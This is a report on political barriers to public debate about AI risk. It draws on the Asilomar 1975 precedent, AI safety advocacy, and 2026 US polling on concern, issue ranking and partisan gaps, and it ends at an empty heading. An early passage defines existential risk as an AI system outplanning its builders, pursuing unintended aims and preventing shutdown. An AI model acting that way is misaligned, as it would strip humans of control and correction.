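# Political barriers to public debate about the risks and impacts of AI

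## What would a public debate about AI risk be, and who has held the debate so far?

Public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is discussion, among citizens as well as specialists, of the harm AI may do and what governments and companies should do about it. Specialists have held most of this debate so far. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that elite meetings and expert opinion had repeatedly made headlines, while the views of the people who will use AI systems and elect the politicians in charge of them had drawn less attention.

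Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For example, a system might outplan the people who built it, pursue an aim they never intended, and prevent anyone from switching it off. Present harms are harms that AI already causes or that people expect soon, such as lost jobs, fraud or damage to children. Someone who has suffered a present harm, such as a worker dismissed by an algorithm without a manager reviewing the case, can describe what happened. Nobody has lived through a permanent loss of human control, so the case for worrying about it rests on argument, and most people hear the argument from someone whose credentials they have to take on trust. This is probably one reason experts have dominated discussion of existential risk in particular.

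People use "public debate" to mean at least three different things. It can mean that the public hears about a risk, which requires little more than news coverage. It can mean that people form views on the risk and exchange them, which requires time and people who argue for different positions. Or it can mean that those views affect decisions, which requires officials or companies that are obliged, or at least inclined, to act on them. A country can have extensive news coverage of AI with little argument about it, or extensive argument that doesn't affect decisions.

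In a 2020 survey by a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported in The Conversation, 64.6% of US adults thought the public should have a say in how society applies scientific research and technology. Only 27.8% agreed that scientists should be able to do their research without consulting the public. Fewer than one in ten trusted Congress or Facebook "mostly" or "very much" to keep society's interest in mind as AI develops. Agreeing with such statements takes little effort, and the question about having a say concerned science in general, so the figures show that people want influence but not how much effort they would put into using it.

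### Asilomar, 1975

Half a century ago, biologists faced the question of whom to consult. In 1974 a group of American scientists worried that recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genes from different organisms, might turn harmless microbes into dangerous ones. They asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments until a conference could weigh the hazards, and their colleagues complied. The conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California.

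*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records who attended and how they made decisions. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning the research, others whom the session chairmen picked, and experts on the hazards. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. They debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the work could go ahead under containment, using secure laboratories and strains of bacteria and virus unlikely to spread to people. Newspaper readers could learn about the risk from the reporters who attended, but they had no way to put their views to the people voting.

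Some outsiders had asked for more. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates over the new biology, cites a letter that Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, sent to the meeting's chief organiser, Paul Berg, shortly before it began. Quade reminded Berg that scientists themselves had urged the public to start discussing the moral and political side of genetic engineering.

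The best-known critique came forty years later from Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that the scientists narrowed the question to the danger they knew best, an accidental escape from the laboratory, and expected everyone else to defer to them. The meeting did not cover the deliberate release of modified organisms, patents, or the effects on farmers and food supplies. These issues became the subject of a long fight over genetically modified crops, with boycotts, wrecked research plots and a case at the World Trade Organization. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

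The organisers left out biological weapons more deliberately. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts how David Baltimore, opening the Asilomar meeting for the organisers, called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then declared the subject outside the meeting's purpose. One working group wanted the final declaration to call for a treaty against military use. The organisers left that out, and participants accepted a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should yet perform. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that wanted public participation, sent a document but no delegate. One organiser later said that most people read it and threw it away.

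Jasanoff and her co-authors overstate their case when they write that the agenda explicitly excluded ethics. Berg and colleagues list ethical and legal concerns among the programme's five subject areas, so ethics had a session, though the meeting's recommendations dealt with containment.

*Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) defends the narrow agenda on the grounds that gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, the meeting had three days, and the urgent question was whether the planned experiments would make anyone ill. In Berg's view, the scientists won public trust because they raised the alarm about their own work and let reporters watch. Hurlbut disagrees, arguing in a 2025 essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society that self-regulation may have won acquiescence for a while but bred distrust later. The two are closer on whether to repeat the exercise, as Berg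 thought the model would fail on questions complicated by economic self-interest and conflicts over deeply held values, and AI raises both.

Public views affected a decision about scientific research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the 1970s. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings in 1976 after learning that Harvard planned a recombinant DNA laboratory in the densely populated city. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and leaders of neighbourhood organisations. In January 1977 the board recommended safeguards stricter than the federal guidelines. Dozens of nearby communities later passed their own rules. The Boston area still developed the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, some of which came to prefer places where the rules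 were already clear. But Cambridge had unusual power over the scientists, because the laboratory was inside the city and public health law allowed the council to forbid the work. Few towns have such power over an AI model that a company trains in another state.

### From the inside game to the headlines

In 2017 AI researchers returned to Pacific Grove for their own small, expert-only meeting to draft principles for their field. The meeting fit the usual approach of AI safety, the research and advocacy community that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Its members have mostly played what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game", doing safety research at leading AI laboratories or pressing for caution from jobs in government and think tanks. Much of this work leaves no public trace. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, the French AI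 safety group CeSIA estimates that 70% of its work is invisible, including private memos and letters written for a single policymaker.

Transformer credits the approach with the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, and with parts of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. President Trump has since rescinded the order, and the EU has moved to weaken and delay its act. These measures may have been easier to undo because few voters had asked for them.

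Meanwhile, some insiders had lost faith in working quietly. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, spent most of its first 24 years on the technical problem of how to build systems far smarter than people without causing a disaster. It concluded that this research was going too slowly, began scaling it back in late 2020, and turned to informing policymakers and the public in 2023. By then, the release of ChatGPT had widened the range of things people in politics would discuss.

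In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories within days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the count eventually passed 31,000. The signatories wrote that decisions about replacing human work or risking control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Yet they proposed that laboratories and independent experts draw up the safety rules and that developers work with policymakers on the laws, with no part for ordinary citizens in either task.

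The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) followed on 30 May. Its one-sentence statement began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the aim was to "open up discussion". The statement succeeded in telling people about existential risk, but the discussion it opened took place largely among people like its signatories. Senator Chuck Schumer, for example, planned to begin a series of forums in Washington that September, where policymakers would discuss the risks with technology leaders such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

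Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Only 100 people were to attend, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, and the government's representative blamed the size of the venue. More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other critics protested in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. According to Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, they complained that the summit was a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems built by the companies now trying to shape the rules. They wanted attention for people fired by an algorithm or profiled by a lender based on their postcode, and they thought the guest list explained the summit's choice of subject.

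By September 2025 the Future of Life Institute had made public consent a condition for developing superintelligence. Its Statement on Superintelligence, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on development until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The short statement does not explain how anyone would measure that buy-in.

### Why include the public, and why not

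The simplest argument for public debate is legitimacy. AI will affect nearly everyone, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that rules that ignore public opinion may lose legitimacy and effectiveness. An elected government can answer that voters already chose it to make such decisions, but that answer is weaker where companies make the decisions and legislators have yet to act.

People outside the field may also know things that experts miss. The Wisconsin researchers suggest in The Conversation that a broader Asilomar meeting would probably have discussed cost and access, and might have averted the high prices of recent gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease. The first claim is plausible, but the second is a lot to attribute to one meeting. One objection to a wider debate is that AI is too complicated for a mass audience. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told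 Transformer that a broad alliance would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the situation, and gave arguments over data centres' water use as an example. Jasanoff and her co-authors argue that opposition to a technology usually reflects different ideas about how to live with it, and seldom a failure to grasp the science. The objection is stronger for technical questions, such as whether a training method makes a model safer, than for questions such as whether an employer should let software dismiss people. Citizens' panels try to meet the objection by having a group drawn by lot hear evidence before it recommends anything.

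Campaigners give a more practical reason for public debate, which is that it can put pressure on companies and governments. Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, argue that a social movement could push both towards the caution the public already favours. But movements can take decades to succeed. British campaigners founded their committee against the slave trade in 1787 and got their act of Parliament in 1807, and abolishing slavery itself took roughly three decades more. That pace will seem far too slow to anyone who expects AI to match human abilities within a few years, and campaigners still disagree over whether to mobilise the public at all. Experts can settle things faster. Berg said one advantage of Asilomar was that it closed the matter before a lasting opposition could form, though the later battles over genetically modified crops suggest that some of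 the delay such opposition causes was only postponed.

Even people who favour public involvement fear partisan polarisation, in which the views of each party's supporters move apart until party predicts opinion. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, told the publication Transformer that what happened with climate change in the United States was the outcome to avoid "at all costs". Elite cues, which are signals from politicians or other leaders about which side of an issue their supporters belong on, can cause this polarisation. Someone with no opinion on whether companies should need a licence to train a large model may form one after hearing a senator they trust call the idea a gift to big business, or a senator from the other party praise it.

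Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to present first and in what terms. A campaigner can present a safety test as protection for children or as a guard against human extinction, and an opponent can present the same test as red tape. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about how to frame it. For example, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that warnings of extinction have won over members of parliament, but argues that they are the wrong way to rouse voters.

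Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people consider important when they judge politics or vote. An issue can become more salient even if the people who raised it don't become more popular. Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads, was unpopular, yet Social Change Lab credits its protests with making home insulation much more prominent and benefiting moderate groups. People can also worry about an issue without giving it much weight when they vote. A voter may tell a pollster that AI is frightening but choose a candidate based on food prices, in which case a politician who has ignored AI loses nothing.

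## If most people worry about AI, why is it not a leading political issue?

In the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, but only a few percent named it when asked which single issue mattered most. This gap is well documented, but it is harder to establish why AI ranks so low.

### How worried Americans are

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned about AI threatening human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The pollsters surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

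*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the survey question as "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Because the wording includes both "could" and "potentially", a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly answer "somewhat concerned". The 73% therefore measures how many people are uneasy about the possibility, but is weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

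Some of the 73% of Americans who said they feared for human survival may have been thinking of terrorists or a hostile government using AI, rather than a system that escapes human control. When Quinnipiac asked the same people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The poll also followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have temporarily raised the 73% figure.

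*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Between 24 and 28 September, the centre asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. Sixty-four per cent said it was too fast, 8% said it was too slow, and a quarter said it was about right. More than half of each party's supporters said it was too fast, though Democrats were more likely to say so.

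Quinnipiac got a higher figure by asking what companies should do. Given four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Together that is 77%, compared with the 64% who answered "too quickly" in AP-NORC's poll. A person can find the present speed tolerable and still say that companies should take more care. Support rose to 86% for making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Most people seem to prefer slowing to stopping, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll published on 18 September, describes the same preference. Most of CBS's respondents also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

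### How much depends on the wording

Roser, who founded the research site Our World in Data, compared five surveys from 2026, by Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five used probability samples, in which pollsters pick people at random. He left out polls of people who volunteer for online panels, because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

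More people were negative than positive about AI in all five polls, but the size of the gap varied with the answer options. Pew asked 3,488 adults in late June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Gallup, which also offered a middle answer, likewise found 9% with a positive view. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in March when it asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% said harm while 34% said good.

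Quinnipiac's survey, which offered no middle answer, found nearly the same negative share as Pew's but a positive share 25 points higher. The questions differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the people in the middle lean towards AI when pressed. The ratio of negative to positive answers is more than five to one in Pew's survey and about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Both are fair summaries of American opinion, and a campaigner or a company can cite whichever suits them.

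Most people with strong views on AI, however, think it is bad for society. In the October Ipsos survey for ABC News and The Washington Post, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Changes in question wording also make it harder to compare polls over time. In 2021 Pew's ratio was only about two to one, but that year Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition that mentioned recognising speech and pictures, which most people would find fairly harmless. Some of the increase in concern since then may come from the new wording.

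Sources conflict more sharply over how fear of losing control of AI has changed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) said this concern was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. It cited a 2023 British government survey and a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to take up AI risk. Seismic questioned roughly 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Yet a claim circulated in 2026 that Seismic had found concern about loss of control falling from 67% to 36% in two years.

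Two of the paper's authors work at Seismic and would be unlikely to describe such a fall as steady. Seismic did its fieldwork in a single month, so measuring a two-year fall would require an earlier survey, possibly one with other questions or other countries. The result also depends on which answers are counted. Quinnipiac's 73% drops to 38% if we count only the "very concerned", so comparing the broader figure from one year with the narrower figure from another would falsely suggest a collapse. The 36% may or may not have come from such a comparison. Unless someone shows that the same question produced both numbers, there is no good reason to believe that concern fell that far. The evidence for a steady 60% is not strong either, since it also comes from different polls, and Trippenbach and colleagues mention others in which concern about AI's harms declined.

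### Where AI ranks

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,554 adults from 6 to 12 July 2026 and asked half of them to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. According to *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), 29% of registered voters named an economic issue, and about half of those meant the cost of living. Government ethics and reform came next at 9%, then immigration at 7%, health care at 5%, and foreign policy and President Trump at 4% each. AI isn't on Pew's chart, which stops at 4%.

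In the full results from Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), 2% of all adults gave answers in the "Tech/AI" category. That share is tiny, but it equals the share for crime and is one percentage point above those for education and the environment, which are established subjects in American politics. The economy was named by 27% of adults, and another 27% gave no answer or didn't know.

Other pollsters made it easier to choose AI by including it in a list of issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports which issues voters picked as the biggest and second biggest facing the country. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts chose a top priority for Congress. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* recorded which three issues senior congressional staff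 expected to matter most to voters. Their answers are evidence of what politicians' offices believe about the public. These beliefs may be wrong, but they affect what the offices work on. AP-NORC polled 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October and let them count several issues among the most important to their vote.

| Poll | Who answered, in 2026 | Question | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
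| Daniller and colleagues | Adults, July | One issue for candidates to talk about, in people's own words | 2%, with other technology | Economy 27% |
| Echelon Insights | Voters, June | Biggest issue, from a list | 1% (4% with second choices) | Cost of living 29% (46%) |
| Navigator Research | Likely voters in contested districts, May | Top priority for Congress, from a list | 1% | Government corruption 15% |
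| Punchbowl News | Senior congressional staff, spring | Three issues that will matter most to voters | 6%, with data centres | Inflation and living costs 93% |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | Adults, October | Issues among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy 85% |

The figure in the last row is much higher than the others. Some of the difference may be real change between spring and October, since AI was in the news a great deal in September, but most of it probably comes from letting people choose more than one issue. The war with Iran had a similar jump. In May, 2% of voters surveyed by Navigator said it should be Congress's top priority, and in October 64% of AP-NORC's respondents counted it among the issues most important to their vote. The low figure in May does not mean that Americans were indifferent to the war.

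Lists can also distort the ranking. Pew gave the other half of its July sample a choice of five issues plus "other". In that half, 19% chose health care and 47% chose the economy, compared with 4% and 27% among those who answered in their own words. AI was not among the five, so respondents had to write it in, and only 3% wrote in something that Pew left uncategorised. But listing AI doesn't seem to raise its share much, because Echelon and Navigator both listed it and only 1% chose it in each poll.

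On election day, 3 November, about four in ten voters told the Associated Press that the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). The survey reached about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News, so chance error in the national figures is small. That leaves roughly three in ten voters for all other issues, including health care, immigration, the war and AI.

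AI was a secondary issue in the American elections of 2026. A third of adults gave it some weight in their vote, but hardly anyone put it first. In July 2025, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) had described concern about AI as close to becoming mainstream. That forecast gets some support from the October figure but almost none from the single-choice polls.

People rank AI higher among their concerns when they look further ahead. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). Elections usually focus on what has already gone wrong, so a worry about the next five years is at a disadvantage.

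### How almost everyone can worry and almost nobody name it

Most voters can worry about AI even if none of them name it as the most important issue, because they can worry about many issues but name only one as the most important. Suppose a hundred voters rate their worry about each issue from zero to ten, and all of them give AI a seven and the cost of living an eight. All hundred would tell a pollster that they worry about AI, but none would name it as the most important issue.

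In Pew's July survey, 49% of adults said they were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, more than the 44% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work. Yet only 2% named technology or AI as the issue for candidates to discuss. Even if all of them were very concerned about AI, they would make up about 4% of that group. Larger shares were very concerned about the costs of electricity (54%), petrol (56%), food, housing and health care. Many people must have been very concerned about several of these issues at once.

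Even a voter who puts AI first needs some way to act on that concern. In the same survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. That was the highest share among the twelve policy areas Pew asked about, followed by 33% for the budget deficit. AP-NORC found in September that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. If worried voters can't tell which candidate would handle AI better, it makes sense for them to vote on another issue. Politicians who see that AI decides few votes then have little reason to work out a position, which leaves voters no better informed at the next election. This explanation is an inference from the polls. Testing it would require comparing districts where candidates took clear and opposing positions on AI with districts where they did not.

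### Why other issues come first

The obvious explanation is that more urgent problems pushed AI down the list of priorities. Daniller and colleagues found that the share of Americans very concerned about petrol prices rose from 34% to 56% between January and July 2026, as military action against Iran disrupted the oil market. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that by October, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) found that supporters of both parties wanted the next Congress to focus on making life affordable and ending the war. Immigration also drew attention.

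Those events can't be the whole explanation, because AI ranked low before most of them. In Seismic's survey of June 2025, people in the five countries placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues point to a similar result in a 2019 study, years before ChatGPT. People always have other concerns, but that doesn't explain why they rank so many of them above AI. None of these pollsters followed the same people as prices rose and fell, so we don't know whether AI would rank higher if petrol became cheap.

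Issue rankings can change, though. For several decades, Pew has asked registered voters which issue they want candidates to discuss. Immigration was named by 1% in October 2002, 9% in August 2006 and 19% in June 2018. Economic answers fell from 55% in October 2002 to 18% in June 2018. A topic at 2% could also rise, though this isn't guaranteed.

Another theory, that people have a limited capacity for worry, doesn't appear to fit the polling on AI. Psychologists who study attitudes to climate change call this a finite pool of worry. As one fear grows, others should shrink, so fear of AI should have fallen in 2026 as fear of petrol prices rose. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that early in the year about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI. In Pew's survey in late June, when petrol prices were well up, the overall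 figure was 52%. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good. These polls surveyed different people, and a proper test would follow the same individuals as their other worries grew. But the results suggest that people can keep worrying about AI while giving their attention, and their vote, to something else.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that AI is not a leading political issue mainly because the danger is remote from ordinary life. They cite the self-reference effect: people remember information better when they connect it to themselves, which is hard to do with an AI takeover. They add that people put up defences against reminders of their own death. People also underestimate how fast exponential growth is, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI seem unrealistic to them.

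All three effects come from general research in psychology, and the paper doesn't test whether any of them keeps AI off voters' lists of priorities. Its experiment compared messages about AI, and the one on extinction did worst. That result fits the explanation but doesn't show which of the three effects was responsible. If people dismissed any mention of mortal danger, as the argument about death suggests, we would not expect 73% to have told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. Defenders could reply that admitting concern to a pollster is easy, and that people start avoiding the subject when asked to do more.

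Nuclear war is a harder case, because few people have lived through a nuclear attack either, yet opposing it became a mass political cause. Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already happened, and that millions of people in the 1950s and 1960s remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is a reasonable explanation for the early peace movement, but it works less well for younger protesters in the 1980s, who knew of those events from school and films, because there are many films about AI too.

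*What's scaring people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, provides better evidence on whether people feel personally threatened by AI. Fifty-five per cent of participants were highly concerned about what AI would do to society, but they split almost evenly on whether they were concerned for themselves. Only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. So people do seem to see AI as a danger to the world more than to their own household. It is unclear whether this makes AI a lower priority for voters, since three in ten chose the state of democracy as the top issue in November, and that is also a concern about society more than about one's own household.

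Search data also offer a clue. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Coverage of one family's story apparently prompted more of these searches than two years of expert warnings had. But searching for an issue takes much less commitment than voting on it, and a burst of news coverage will produce searches on almost any subject.

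The last main explanation is that AI already influences votes through other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people see AI as one part of a system that makes life more pressured and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. In Seismic's survey, women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than average, and 57% of all respondents were concerned about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues connect this to other research in which poorer people were less likely to trust institutions. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, similarly told GZERO Media before the elections that he expected AI to be "background music" that would make people more anxious about the economy without dominating the campaign.

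If they are right, the rankings understate AI's importance. Electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025, and data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services, accounted for about 40% of the growth in demand, according to GZERO Media. A voter angry about a power bill will tell a pollster "the cost of living", and a graduate who can't find a first job will say "the economy". The pollster will count both as economic answers. Pollsters could test this by asking people who name the economy what they have in mind and how far they blame AI for it, but none of the polls in the table did. Seismic's link between income and worry is only a correlation, and a simpler reading is that better-off people expect to gain from AI and poorer people expect to lose from it.

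Seismic's focus groups suggest another reason, though its report mentions it only in passing. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the threat to their own job with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or make themselves harder to replace. Someone who thinks this way can be very worried about AI and still ask nothing of a candidate. Focus groups are small, so the finding is tentative, but it would explain why the common fear of losing work to AI produces so little demand for laws.

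In 2026, data centres were the closest AI came to being a leading political issue. They fit both the argument about personal experience and the argument about other grievances, because nearby residents can blame a specific site for noise or higher bills. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults opposed a data centre in their community. In October, Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, according to EconoTimes. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in the network's exit polls, data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue.

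These figures do not measure concern about AI's larger risks, because a person can object to a data centre without having any view on whether the models inside it are safe. Objecting also did not always change how people voted. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having a new one in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

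## Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

By autumn 2026, AI had become a partisan issue in the United States only on some questions. Supporters of both parties mostly agreed that AI is risky and that companies should have to test it, but they disagreed about how serious the danger is and whether the government was doing enough about it.

### How far apart the parties' supporters are

The gap between Republicans and Democrats ranges from zero to 24 percentage points, depending on the question. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found a one-point gap on whether people were more concerned than excited about AI. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) found the widest gap, 24 points, on whether the risks are very serious.

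Other polls fall in between. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) still called AI "relatively nonpartisan" in July. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers 5,119. Axios and the Harris Poll asked about AI as part of their yearly ranking of corporate reputations (Axios, 2026).

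| Question | Poll, 2026 unless stated | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want mandatory safety tests before release | Cawley, June | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| See AI as at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Say the industry needs guardrails | Cawley, June | 82% | 77% | 5 |
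| Expect AI to affect the country badly | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Opinion of AI has improved in the past year | Axios, May | 35% | 44% | 9 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, February | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Say AI is developing too fast | Labow, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
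| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Call the risks of AI very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Much of the variation comes from how strong an opinion the pollster asks for. The Wisconsin researchers counted everyone who saw AI as at least somewhat risky, while YouGov counted only those who chose "very serious". The two polls asked different people different questions, so comparing them is only an illustration, but if the same people had answered both, about six in ten of the Democrats who saw a risk would have called it very serious, compared with about a third of the Republicans. YouGov also polls volunteers, and it ran this poll from 18 to 21 September, just after President Trump had attacked AI "doomers" online. Some of the 24 points may have been new that month.

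The partisan gap also grows when a question about AI is also about the president. In 2024, with Joe Biden in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, a year into Trump's second term, the gap had reversed, with 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats saying so. Most of these people were probably judging whoever was in charge, since the changes in AI over that time, though large, would not make Republicans more confident in regulators and Democrats less so.

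In a separate Pew survey from March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. Anderson and Bishop note that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, compared with only a third of Republicans. A campaigner who recommends a rule because Europe already has it would therefore please Democrats and put off Republicans.

The partisan gap also varies with the type of harm. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment, a subject the parties had fought over for decades. The figures were much closer for children's safety online (66% and 57%) and privacy (74% and 65%). In each party, 57% expected AI to help medical research. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a similar pattern in what people want from the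 government. Democrats gave more weight to the environment and Republicans to economic growth and competition with China, while both wanted to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

The nine-point gap in the Axios poll measures a difference in how views of AI have changed, not in how favourable they are. A person who used to hate AI and now only dislikes it would count as more positive. Fox News asked voters directly about favourability and found that 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. At most 39% of Democrats can have had a favourable view, so the gap in favourability was at least 14 points.

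### Republicans used to be the more worried party

Pew found that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025. Among Democrats, the share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Republicans' earlier unease fits five survey experiments in which psychologists found that more conservative people saw AI as riskier and trusted it less.

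Trump's enthusiasm for the industry may explain why Republicans relaxed. If they were taking a cue from him, their views of particular companies should have moved as well. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. But Anthropic, which had angered the administration by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, had a gap of only one point. If voters simply copied their leaders, Republicans should have marked Anthropic down. Perhaps few people had followed the quarrel, or perhaps Democrats' growing dislike of AI companies cancelled out any credit they gave Anthropic for refusing.

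Differences in who uses AI don't explain why Democrats worry about it more than Republicans do. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel of workers to show that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference became statistically insignificant once the study controlled for education, and it reversed among people in the same occupations and industries. Democrats therefore use AI slightly more because of the jobs they do. The parties were indistinguishable in their fear of losing work to AI through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 points had opened by the first quarter of 2026. That gap is small and recent, and one more quarter of data could erase it.

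There is also little sign that the parties' supporters moved further apart during the first half of 2026. The Annenberg researchers put the same questions to nearly the same people in February–March and again in June–July. The share saying the government had done too little rose in both parties, and the gap between them went from 24 points to 22. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. No pollster appears to have repeated a question in this way before and after September, when the argument over slowing AI down reached the president.

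### How a new issue acquires party sides

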